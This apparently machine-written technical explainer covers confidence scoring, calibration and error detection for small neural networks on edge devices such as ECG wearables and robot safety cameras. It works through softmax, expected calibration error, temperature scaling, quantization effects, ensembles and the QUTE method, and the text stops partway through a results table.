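# Confidence-aware inference and error detection for neural networks in safety-critical edge devices

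## What can go wrong when a neural network runs on an edge device?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program gives the right output for most of the training examples. Inference is one run of the trained network on a new input. An edge device, such as a heart monitor on the skin or a camera above a robot arm, does the inference itself, near the sensor, instead of sending the data to a server.

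Engineers run neural networks on edge devices to reduce delay, work within limited bandwidth and protect privacy (Ahmed, 2024, *Scalable and Efficient Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction in Edge-AI Accelerators*). On wearables, this also avoids draining the battery through radio transmission and relying on a connection that can drop out (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026, *From Biosignals to Bedside*).

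Nobody checks each result, so a wrong output goes straight to whatever acts on it. In a medical monitor or a machine controller, this can injure someone. One response is confidence-aware inference, in which the device also computes a measure of how doubtful each prediction is. Error detection complements this by checking for signs that a bad input or a hardware fault has spoiled the result.

All of this has to fit into very little memory. In *QUTE*, a paper on uncertainty estimates for very small devices, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) used two microcontroller boards that give a fair idea of the range. The smaller one has 256 KB of flash, which permanently stores the program and the weights, and 64 KB of RAM, which holds intermediate results. It runs at 80 MHz and typically draws 25 milliwatts. The larger one has 2 MB of flash and 512 KB of RAM, runs at 216 MHz and draws 285 milliwatts. An uncompressed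 colour picture of 150 by 150 pixels would overflow the smaller board's RAM, so a safety check that needs a second copy of the network may not fit.

### From the sensor to the action

A wearable device can classify heart rhythm from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the small voltage that the heart produces with each beat, which electrodes pick up on the skin. *A Tiny Transformer for Low-Power Arrhythmia Classification on Microcontrollers* (Busia, Scrugli and colleagues, 2024) presents a network for this job. Filters first remove slow drift and power-line noise, and an algorithm finds the tall peak in each beat. The software then cuts out 198 samples around the peak, roughly half a second of signal, and measures the time to the previous and next peaks. The network takes these samples and intervals as input. It has about 6,000 weights, stored as 8-bit integers, and needs 49 kB of memory. On the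 low-power processor used in the paper, one inference takes 4.28 milliseconds and 0.09 millijoules. At 70 beats a minute, inference uses about 9 joules a day.

The network has five classes: normal beats, extra beats from the upper part of the heart (supraventricular), extra beats from the lower chambers (ventricular), fusion beats and unclassifiable beats. Its last layer produces one raw score z for each class. A classifier of this type normally passes the raw scores through the softmax function, which turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

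p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_5))

Suppose the raw scores for a beat are 3, 2, 0, −1 and −2. Softmax converts them to 0.69 for normal, 0.25 for supraventricular, and about 0.05 in total for the other three classes. The network predicts "normal" with a confidence score of 0.69, the largest of the five numbers. If the network is well calibrated, beats with that score are normal 69% of the time, but softmax doesn't guarantee calibration. Softmax also always divides a total of 1 among the five classes, even when the input belongs to none of them.

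After the network makes a prediction, the device still has to decide what to do. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a bachelor thesis about a camera that controls access to a hazardous area, defines this last step as a separate decision rule that turns the class probabilities into "grant" or "deny". A heart monitor also has such a rule, which might alert the wearer only after a run of suspicious beats.

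Person detection is the standard vision task for microcontrollers, according to *Wake Vision* (2024), which introduces a dataset for it. *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) reports more than 90% accuracy within 32 kB of RAM, which suits a chip that costs $1.60. That accuracy can still mean almost one wrong picture in ten, which is far too many if the camera is the only thing protecting a worker from a robot.

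Industrial systems use more hardware and a rule based on distance. The prototype in Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a project of two German research institutes, divides the area around a robot arm into three zones. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the first zone, slows down when the system detects them in the second, and stops when they are in the third. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, tested a similar scheme on a working electric-motor line, with a laser scanner (LiDAR) instead of a camera. Their robot ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, and a worker had to approach it every 12 to 15 minutes, so the network monitored perhaps 20 to 25 visits. The scheme evidently works on a real line, but that is far too few visits to reveal a failure that happens once in ten thousand.

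### Errors on ordinary inputs

A network can be wrong even when the sensor is clean, the input resembles the training data and the hardware works correctly. Training finds weights that do well on most examples, but the network still gets some wrong.

The heart monitor shows how a good average can hide this. The 8-bit network of Busia and colleagues reached 98.97% accuracy on recordings without added noise, but in the same test it classified 388 of 2,781 supraventricular beats as normal, about one in seven. These errors barely lower the average because 89% of the beats in the dataset are normal, so a program that answered "normal" every time would score 89%. The test was also lenient. Busia and colleagues shuffled the beats before splitting them, so beats from the same patient appear in both the training and test data. The network would probably make more errors on a new wearer.

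For the camera, the ordinary error is missing a worker in good light. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* lists unusual poses and partial occlusion among the cases in which conventional person detectors often fail. In a factory, it is not unusual for a worker to be half hidden behind a pallet.

### Corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs

A corrupted input is a familiar kind of input degraded by noise, blur, motion or a failing sensor. ECG electrodes often produce such inputs. Oloko-Oba and colleagues describe how changes in contact area, pressure and moisture alter the electrical resistance between skin and electrode, and how movement makes the problem worse. Electrode movement is especially troublesome because the disturbance can look like an extra heartbeat. Busia and colleagues added real recordings of such disturbances to their test signals. When the noise had half the power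 of the signal, a network trained only on clean data lost almost 8 percentage points of accuracy. Training on a mix of noise levels cut the loss to less than 1.2 points, but the remaining loss was uneven across beat types. Across the mix of noise levels, the 8-bit network recognised only 78% of supraventricular beats, down from 85% without noise.

Spatter on the lens, fog, frost or motion blur can corrupt the camera's pictures. An engineer might well recognise the person in a corrupted picture, but the pixels no longer resemble the training pictures closely enough for the network to do so.

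An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that the training data did not contain. Busia and colleagues left out the recordings with paced beats, as most studies of this dataset do, so the paced beats of a wearer with a pacemaker would be out of distribution for their network. Softmax would still spread its probabilities over the five classes. One of these classes is for unclassifiable beats, but it could not be relied on to identify paced beats, because it had only 15 examples in the whole dataset and the 8-bit network recognised two of them.

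For the camera, the counterpart is a person wearing protective gear that no training picture showed. Partly for this reason, PROTECT adds conventional motion detection, which uses no neural network. Such cases can be hard to separate from ordinary errors, because a crouching worker is out-of-distribution only if the training pictures included no crouching people. Ahmed adds that networks tend to give overconfident predictions on data that differ from their training data, so a high score is weak evidence that an input resembled the training data.

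### Hardware faults

In all the cases so far, the chip computes exactly what the designers specified, but a hardware fault can make it compute something else. Manufacturing defects, ageing, temperature and radiation can disturb the stored weights, intermediate results or output. A soft error is a temporary change in a stored or computed bit, caused for example by a radiation particle or a dip in the supply voltage.

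The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit changes. If a weight of 5 is stored as the 8-bit integer 00000101, flipping the last bit changes it to 4, which probably won't change the prediction. Flipping the first bit, which carries the sign, changes the weight to −123. According to the literature review in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), Hong and colleagues found that single flips in the most significant bits of the weights can make a network's output nearly random.

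How long a hardware fault affects the output depends on where it occurs. A fault in an intermediate result spoils one inference, but if it hits a weight in memory, every inference uses the wrong number until something reloads the weights. In the heart monitor, such a weight could push beat after beat towards "normal". In the camera, it could suppress the response to people for a whole shift, even with a clean lens and good light. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a hardware fault changes the output without a crash or an error message. The softmax outputs would still add up to 1, and the display would show no sign of the fault.

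### Noisy data and limited knowledge

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. If noise hides part of the heartbeat, more training examples will not recover it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more training examples can reduce it. For the camera, pictures of people in protective gear would do this. Ghanathe and Wilton point out that corrupted inputs often involve both kinds. A flipped weight fits neither description well, and Ahmed treats it separately as uncertainty about whether the chip still works correctly.

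### Flags, monitors and safe states

A flag signals that a prediction should not be used as it stands, and the monitor is the component that raises flags. The simplest monitor flags every prediction whose confidence score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would flag the heartbeat in the softmax example.

A monitor can fail by flagging a correct prediction, which is a false alarm, or by not flagging a wrong one, which is a missed failure. If the network mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, that is a misclassification rather than a false alarm, and the monitor should flag it. A stricter threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. A monitor that flagged every prediction would miss no failures, but it would be useless because its flags wouldn't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones.

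The same trade-off appears wherever a device compares a number with a limit. *ArrythML* (Nagarajan and Polachan, 2026) detects arrhythmia with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal ECG segments and reproduces abnormal ones poorly. The device reports an abnormality when the reproduction error exceeds the mean error on normal segments by more than one standard deviation. If the errors on normal segments followed a bell curve, about one in six of those segments would trigger a false alarm. That rate may be tolerable for a screening tool, but it would be too high for a monitor that stops a production line, and people switch off alarms that are so often false.

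False alarms can also harm patients. Oloko-Oba and colleagues warn that simplistic checks for bad signals sometimes reject atrial fibrillation, a serious irregular heart rhythm, as corrupted data.

The response to a flag should depend on what the device does. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide to the main international standard for systems that perform safety functions, describes a safety function as one that keeps risk at an accepted level. If it fails, the risk of harm rises. The standard grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. IEC (2022), the body that publishes the standard, gives the example of a valve that closes when equipment carrying a patient moves too fast, bringing the equipment to a safe stop. Stopping the robot arm when a person comes near is also a safety function.

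The safe state is the condition a system enters to prevent harm when it can no longer be trusted. For the robot arm, this usually means standing still. If the camera fails and the arm stops when nobody is nearby, the factory loses some production. The standard, as Schneider Electric quotes it, uses the term "safe failure" for a failure that needlessly triggers the safety function and puts the equipment into a safe state. The heart monitor has no equally safe option, because nobody can stop the heart while the device recovers, and a monitor that goes silent may leave a dangerous rhythm unnoticed. The best it can do is report that it has no valid reading and request a new measurement or a person to check the signal.

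A silent error is worse than a detected one. A detected error is still a problem, but it leaves time to stop the arm or repeat the measurement. A silent error doesn't, because the output "no person" looks the same whether the camera is blinded or the floor is empty. The direction of the error matters too. In the access system of Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, a wrong "grant" is worse than a wrong "deny" because it lets someone into the hazardous area instead of just annoying an authorised worker.

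### No true labels in the field

Errors are easy to find in the laboratory because every test input has a true label, the correct answer that someone attached to it, and a script can count how often the network's output differs from that label. A device in use has no such labels. Ghanathe and Wilton start from the problem that small devices often run in remote places where true labels never arrive, so a method that needs them to calculate an error rate cannot work there.

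If a wearable gets labels at all, they come from a second instrument, a clinician's judgement or the wearer's own report. Oloko-Oba and colleagues note that each of these sources brings delay, noise and gaps. One validation study they describe compared a wrist device with an ECG patch that participants wore for 14 days. This is a reasonable way to test a product but impractical in everyday use, since a person who wears the patch anyway has little need for the wristband. Labelling every frame from the camera would likewise require someone to watch the floor all day, and the camera would then be unnecessary because that person could stop the robot.

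Even laboratory labels may be wrong. Nagarajan and Polachan examined their network's apparent mistakes and concluded that several might be early signs of arrhythmia that the reference annotations marked as normal. They attributed others to noise. Their best network found 84% of the abnormal segments, but only after they had removed the ambiguous cases from the test. A wearable in daily use cannot remove such cases, and it has to flag possible errors using only what is on the device at that moment: the input, the values inside the network, the output and the state of the hardware.

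## How far can the network's own confidence score be trusted?

Flagging possible errors by confidence score requires the least extra computation, because the device already computes the softmax outputs. But the scores can differ from the share of predictions that are correct, and wrong predictions can score as high as right ones or higher. Temperature scaling, the usual fix, corrects the first problem but leaves the ranking of predictions almost unchanged.

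### What calibration means

In a calibrated network, every confidence score matches the share of right predictions. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, give a formal condition that amounts to:

P(prediction is right | confidence score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

This condition applies only to the top class, but a stricter version applies to all the softmax outputs. Under the stricter version, of the heartbeats that get 0.69 for normal and 0.25 for supraventricular, 69% would have to be normal and 25% supraventricular. The weaker version is enough for a monitor that uses only the largest output.

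A single prediction is either right or wrong, so testers can only check calibration on groups of predictions. They run the network on labelled test inputs, sort the predictions into bins by confidence score, and calculate each bin's mean score and accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean score. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

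*EdgeBoost* (Said and Landsiedel, 2025) plots accuracy against confidence for networks designed for phones and microcontrollers. One of them, MobileNetV3-Small, has 2.5 million weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it was right only about half the time when its confidence score was 0.9.

### Measuring the gap

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and accuracy:

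ECE = (n_1/n) · |acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_M/n) · |acc_M − conf_M|

Here n is the number of predictions, n_j the number in bin j, acc_j the share of those that are right, and conf_j their mean score. For example, if 60 of 100 predictions have a score of 0.95 and 51 of those are right, the accuracy in that bin is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. If the other 40 have a score of 0.65 and 26 are right, the gap in their bin is 0. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

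The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 32 of the forty predictions had been right. With two bins, the ECE would be 0.12, because the network is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. With a single wide bin, these errors cancel, so the mean score is 0.83, 83 of the 100 predictions are right, and the ECE is 0. Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated network look miscalibrated, because they hold few predictions. In a bin of ten predictions with a score of 0.8, the score and the accuracy typically differ by about 0.1 through chance alone, even if the network is perfectly calibrated. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, count this dependence on bins as a major limitation of ECE.

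Averaging over classes can hide even more miscalibration. For example, a heart monitor might give a score of 0.97 to each of 1,000 beats and classify 900 as normal and 100 as supraventricular. If 896 of the normal classifications and 74 of the supraventricular ones are right, overall accuracy is 97% and the ECE is 0. Yet a supraventricular classification with a score of 0.97 is right only 74% of the time. A separate ECE for each predicted class would reveal this, provided the test data contain enough rare beats. Binning all the softmax outputs together soon becomes impossible. According to *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), the number of bins is enormous on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

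Two other measures avoid bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the softmax outputs and the truth, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the output for the true class:

Brier = (p_1 − y_1)² + … + (p_C − y_C)²

NLL = −ln(p_true)

In the Brier formula, C is the number of classes, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Testers average both measures over the test set, and lower is better. In the softmax example, the network gave the heartbeat 0.69 for normal and 0.25 for supraventricular. If the heartbeat is normal, the Brier score is 0.16 and the NLL is 0.37. If it is supraventricular, they rise to 1.04 and 1.37. NLL penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. An output of 0.001 for the true class gives an NLL of 6.9.

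Both are proper scores, which means a network gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. But both also improve when the network makes fewer mistakes, so they don't measure calibration alone.

### Why training produces overconfidence

Training usually minimises the NLL on the training examples, which rewards higher scores long after the classification is right. In the heartbeat example, the raw scores are 3, 2, 0, −1 and −2. If the label is "normal" and training triples all the raw scores, the output for normal rises from 0.69 to 0.95 and the NLL falls from 0.37 to 0.05, but the prediction doesn't change. A network with enough weights eventually gets almost all the training examples right, so near-certain scores are justified on those examples. On new inputs, the network makes more mistakes, but its scores stay high.

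Said and Landsiedel's measurements fit this account. An MCUNet with 0.75 million weights, designed for microcontrollers, had an ECE of only 0.4% on ImageNet. It is too small to memorise the 1.28 million training pictures. It was also right only 41.5% of the time, so a low ECE doesn't imply high accuracy. MobileNetV3-Small, with 2.5 million weights and only 50,000 training pictures from CIFAR-100, had an ECE of 14.8%. The two networks also differ in design, which may also have affected their ECEs.

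Some training methods keep confidence scores lower. Label smoothing, for example, sets the target for the true class slightly below 1. With five classes and the setting that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the targets are 0.96 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others, so raising an output above 0.96 increases the training loss.

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 (as cited by Hekler and colleagues) that the image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident. Newer ones can be underconfident. When Hekler and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, it was right on 86.2% of ImageNet pictures but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 because its confidence scores were too low. They did not isolate the cause but suspect the model's design, the huge pretraining datasets or the training methods. A developer therefore has to measure whether a network's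 scores are too high or too low, as well as the size of the error.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the scores of a finished network with one number, the temperature T. The developer freezes the weights and runs the network on a validation set, labelled data that played no part in training. A search then finds the T that gives the lowest NLL on this set when the softmax uses z/T instead of z:

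p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_C/T))

The training data is unsuitable for choosing T, because the network's high scores are mostly justified on that data. A T above 1 lowers the confidence scores, and a T below 1 raises them. With T = 2, the heartbeat's output for normal falls from 0.69 to 0.49, and its output for supraventricular rises from 0.25 to 0.30. Normal still has the highest output, because dividing all the raw scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The weights, predicted classes and accuracy stay the same.

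The method stores one number on the device and performs one division per class. If the developer builds the division into the weights of the last layer, the method adds no storage or computation.

Temperature scaling takes little effort and greatly reduces calibration error on familiar inputs. Said and Landsiedel fitted T separately for each task and cut MobileNetV3-Small's ECE from 14.8% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 12.6% to 3.7% on a set of car photographs. Hekler and colleagues cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. More flexible methods, which fit a curve instead of one number, did better on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on four sets of medical images. These two methods helped less with breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays than with skin lesions.

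A single temperature T can only correct the scores on average. In the example of the 1,000 beats, the "normal" results need higher scores and the "supraventricular" results need lower ones, so no one value of T can correct both groups.

### A calibrated score can still miss the errors

If the developer replaces every score of 0.95 with 0.85 in the earlier example of 100 predictions, the ECE falls from 0.06 to 0. But 9 of the 23 wrong predictions still share the higher score, now 0.85, with 51 right ones, so no threshold can separate them.

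For a flag, the order of the scores matters more than their values. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, the curve shows how the share of wrong predictions that the monitor flags rises with the share of right ones that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves. The area under it has a simple meaning. Pick one right and one wrong prediction at random:

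AUROC = P(right one has the higher score) + ½ · P(scores are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong prediction scores below every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 77 right and 23 wrong predictions in the example form 1,771 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher score in 714 pairs and the same score in 823. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (714 + 411.5)/1,771, or 0.64. It was also 0.64 before the correction.

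A network that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.9 has an ECE of 0, because its scores match its accuracy. But identical scores can't help separate errors from correct predictions, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Even researchers sometimes confuse calibration with ranking. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trust-informed Decision-Making Through An Uncertainty-Aware Stacked Neural Networks Framework*, write that in an optimally calibrated model, all correct predictions would ideally fall on the certain side of a threshold and all incorrect ones on the other. That would be perfect ranking. A calibrated model must make some confident mistakes, because one in twenty of its predictions with a score of 0.95 has to be wrong. Still, they are right to be concerned that a threshold lets confidently wrong predictions through.

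Temperature scaling does little about this. With two classes, it cannot change the order of the scores. With more classes, some pairs of predictions swap places, but the method has no mechanism for ranking the wrong ones lower. Said and Landsiedel report that calibration raised accuracy on the car photographs by up to 9 percentage points when the network was allowed to abstain. This gain doesn't prove that the ranking improved, because scaling lowers an overconfident network's scores and the same threshold then rejects more predictions.

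### Corrupted inputs

The validation set normally contains clean data, so T is right for clean data. Roschewitz and colleagues trace the concern about other data to a 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues, and recent measurements show how large the problem can be. The CIFAR-10 rows below come from Ghanathe and Wilton, who tested small ResNet-type image classifiers on clean and corrupted pictures from that ten-class dataset. The other rows come from *TrustMix* by Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), who tested larger networks at the highest of five corruption levels, with and without temperature scaling.

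| Network and pictures | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | ECE after scaling, clean | ECE after scaling, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.280 | not tested | not tested |
| Largest ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.056 | 0.426 | not tested | not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.041 | 0.225 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.101 |

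On corrupted pictures, the accuracy of the largest ResNet fell from 89% to 25%. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence score fell only from about 0.95 to 0.68, far too little to match the loss of accuracy. The smallest ResNet was less overconfident on corrupted pictures, which matters when choosing a method for a small device.

The Vision Transformer was the exception. Its predictions got much worse, with NLL rising from 0.84 to 3.25, but its confidence scores fell roughly in step with its accuracy, and its ECE even improved. After temperature scaling, the scores no longer matched accuracy as well. Hekler and colleagues describe a mechanism that would explain this. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the error in a network that starts out underconfident. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so it can no longer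 offset the effect of corruption. In their own tests, temperature scaling worsened the ECE of EVA, a recent network, by 0.034 at the highest corruption level.

Developers of medical devices shouldn't count on that margin. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on skin images, calibration error rose in every network, including ConvNeXt, as corruption made classification worse.

Ziomek and colleagues leave the network unchanged and blend its raw scores with a cautious default, which gets more weight as the input's features move away from the training data. On corrupted images, this gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.192 for the WideResNet and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, but the device has to compute a distance for every input.

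The other remedy is to add images unrelated to the task to the data for fitting T, which requires no extra computation on the device. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested this remedy with photographs of textures. It improved calibration under realistic changes, such as a different mammography scanner or a different stain for tissue samples. About one texture for every ten ordinary validation images worked well. However, the added textures sometimes clearly increased calibration error on ordinary inputs, so they may do more harm than good on a device that mostly receives ordinary inputs.

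### Eight bits or fewer

Developers usually quantize a network for a small device, which means storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter, but the rounding slightly shifts the raw scores.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the exact condition under which rounding changes a prediction, and it applies to any classifier that picks the class with the highest raw score. The second-highest class overtakes the highest only if rounding raises its score, relative to the top score, by more than the gap between them. If no raw score moves by as much as half that gap, the predicted class stays the same.

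Rounding can change the confidence score even when the predicted class stays the same. In the heartbeat example, the raw score for normal is 1 higher than the raw score for supraventricular. If rounding lowers the first by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, the prediction is still "normal", but the confidence score drops from 0.69 to 0.56. A test that compares only accuracy before and after quantization would miss this drop.

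*An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports that quantization mostly flips low-confidence predictions, many of which were already wrong, so accuracy hardly suffers. Overconfidence may even help preserve accuracy, and a network trained to be better calibrated may lose more of it when quantized. Temperature scaling avoids this conflict because it doesn't change the trained weights.

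Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of three networks for mobile devices on CIFAR-100 and on images of colorectal tissue. Calibration and accuracy both worsened as the number of bits fell, and both were extremely poor with 4-bit intermediate results. MobileOne was the best calibrated of the three on CIFAR-100 at full precision, but it was very poorly calibrated after quantization. Temperature scaling corrected the calibration of most of the networks, but not that of MobileOne with 4-bit weights. The paper shows ECE only in charts, and published ECE values for small 8-bit networks are scarce.

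Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, quantized detectors that find pedestrians, cyclists and other objects in street scenes to 8 bits. The share of detections that were right fell from 72% to 55% in a detector with 43.7 million weights, but rose slightly, from 63% to 65%, in one with 11.2 million. Karjol and Hanna call this "precision calibration", but they did not compare confidence scores with accuracy, so the figures show only that 8-bit quantization can make one network's detections much less reliable without harming another's.

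Results for language models, which are vastly larger, are also mixed. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the ECE rises as the number of bits falls, with modest losses at 4 bits and severely unstable confidence at 3. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), 4-bit storage lowered one model's confidence by 13% and 11% on two datasets but changed little in most cases. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found improved calibration in some vision-language models. None of these results predicts how quantization will affect a heart monitor with 6,000 weights, so the developer has to measure the effect on the network that goes into the product.

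The same goes for fitting T. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends calibrating at the precision the product will use. For temperature scaling, this means quantizing first and then running the labelled validation set through the 8-bit network. Engineers also use the word "calibration" for choosing the number ranges of the 8-bit format, so the two steps are easy to confuse. Karjol and Hanna used 1,024 unlabelled images to choose those ranges, a step that does not bring scores into line with accuracy.

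Comparing an 8-bit network's predictions with those of its full-precision original can reveal errors that the confidence score misses. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) tested this on mammograms with four network designs. In all four, disagreement between the two versions separated right from wrong predictions better than confidence did. The comparison requires storing both networks and running each on every image, which rules it out on most small devices, but a developer can use it before release to find inputs on which the 8-bit version's predictions differ from the original's.

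## Which uncertainty methods fit on a small device?

A single confidence score often fails to separate right predictions from wrong ones, so many uncertainty methods compare several predictions for the same input. If these disagree, at least one must be wrong. Each extra prediction takes memory or time, and the best-known methods can exceed the 256 KB of flash on the smaller of the two boards described earlier. A few small extra output layers fit comfortably. Several complete copies of a network as tiny as the heart monitor's would probably fit too.

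### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, which the developer trains separately from different random starting weights. Training pushes them all towards the same answers on the training data, but nothing makes them agree on other inputs. The device runs all K networks and averages their softmax outputs:

p = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K) / K

Suppose two networks classify a heartbeat distorted by a loose electrode. One gives 0.90 for normal and 0.05 for supraventricular, and the other gives 0.30 and 0.65. The averages are 0.60 and 0.35. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the first network alone would have accepted the prediction, while the ensemble flags it. But if both networks make the same mistake with high confidence, their average is also high and the error goes undetected.

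Even two networks can improve accuracy and calibration. Ghanathe and Wilton tested a pair of ResNet-8 networks, small image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.049 to 0.015.

An ensemble of K networks needs K sets of weights and takes K times as long to run, because a microcontroller runs the networks one after another. But the networks can share the program code. On the larger board, a second network doubled the running time but added only 27 KB of flash to a keyword recogniser and 79 KB to the image classifier.

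Using five networks instead of one would be a modest burden for the heart monitor. It would add about 24 KB of weights, lengthen inference to 21 milliseconds per beat and raise energy use from about 9 to 45 joules a day. A 100 milliampere-hour battery at 3.7 volts holds about 1,300 joules, so the ensemble would use 3 or 4% of it per day. The developer would still have to test whether networks this small disagree on the beats they are likely to misclassify.

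### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's internal values at each step. Monte Carlo dropout continues this during inference. The device runs the network K times on the same input, switching off a different random selection each time, and averages the outputs with the same formula as for a deep ensemble. This needs no extra weights, but it takes K passes and a source of random numbers.

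Dropout can hurt very small networks, which have little spare capacity. When Ghanathe and Wilton switched off a tenth of the values in their four-layer network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), its NLL on clean pictures rose from 0.29 to 0.38 and its ECE from 0.014 to 0.071. The larger ResNet-8 improved, with NLL falling from 0.52 to 0.40. Ghanathe and Wilton left dropout out of their board tests because they consider the special module it needs impractical on microcontrollers.

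### Early-exit ensembles

An early exit is an extra classifier attached partway through a network. The device can save time by stopping there if the input is easy. An early-exit ensemble instead runs the whole network and averages the outputs of all the exits. The exits share most of the layers, so one pass yields several predictions.

The shallow exits are poor classifiers. On a ResNet with three blocks of layers, exits after the first and second blocks were right 60% and 71% of the time, compared with 84% at the final exit. The usual remedy, which Qendro and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each exit extra layers. According to Ghanathe and Wilton, this adds 397,000 parameters. At one byte each, they would need more than the smaller board's entire flash. The device also has to hold large intermediate results in RAM for the exits.

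A single-pass method can also be slower than running two separate networks. On the keyword task, the early-exit ensemble took 51.7 milliseconds on the larger board, while two complete networks took 45.4 milliseconds.

### QUTE: learning from exits that are later removed

QUTE, Ghanathe and Wilton's own method, tries to keep the benefit of early exits without their cost. It builds on the earlier comparison of ResNets on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, in which the smallest was less overconfident than the largest. The full results cover networks of one to four blocks:

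| Blocks | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Fall in mean confidence, fog | Fall in mean confidence, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 20% | 0.280 | 30% | 7% |
| 2 | 78% | 21% | 0.252 | 24% | −1% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 0.253 | 18% | 12% |
| 4 | 89% | 25% | 0.426 | 11% | 13% |

On corrupted images, the largest network's calibration error stands out while the other three networks' errors are close together, so overconfidence does not rise steadily with size. In fog, the smaller the network, the more its confidence drops. With random noise, the confidence of the two smallest networks barely changes, and in one of them it rises slightly. Ghanathe and Wilton conclude that shallow layers pick up the epistemic uncertainty that fog causes, while deep layers are better at picking up the aleatoric uncertainty from noise. A good monitor would therefore use both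 shallow and deep layers.

QUTE places several small output heads side by side at the end of the network. Since all of them receive the same features, ordinary training could make them nearly identical, and averaging identical predictions achieves nothing. The early exits prevent this during training:

1. The developer attaches K early exits at different depths and K output heads at the end. Each head contains a small filter layer with the same shape as a layer in its partner exit.
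2. Before each batch of training examples, the software copies the weights of that layer from the exit to the head.
3. The whole network trains on the batch. The errors of the new heads count at least three times as much as those of the original output, and each head has a slightly different weighting.
4. Before the next batch, the software overwrites the head's filter layer with the exit's updated weights. The rest of the network therefore adapts to filters that come from different depths.
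5. For the last tenth of the training, the main network's weights stay fixed while the heads continue to learn.

The developer then deletes the early exits and the original output, which is deleted because it is overconfident. The device runs the main network once and averages the outputs of the K heads. For ResNet-8, the heads add 8,200 parameters, about a fiftieth of what the early-exit ensemble adds.

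The copying matters. Without it, the same set of heads was about 15% worse at detecting drops in accuracy.

#### Size and speed on two boards

Ghanathe and Wilton ran the methods on the two STM32 boards, with two heads, two exits or two networks in each case. As the paper stood in November 2024, the sizes, which include program code, and the times per prediction were:

| Method | Keywords, larger board | Keywords, smaller board | CIFAR-10, larger board | CIFAR-10, smaller board |
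|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 295 KB, 22.7 ms | 85 KB, 161 ms | 344 KB, 58.0 ms | 188 KB, 291 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 322 KB, 45.4 ms | 111 KB, 321 ms | 423 KB, 116.2 ms | 1.9 KB too big |
| Early-exit ensemble | 362 KB, 51.7 ms | 158 KB, 376 ms | 736 KB, 65.4 ms | 270 KB too big |
| QUTE | 298 KB, 24.1 ms | 93 KB, 173 ms | 355 KB, 59.6 ms | 201 KB, 298 ms |

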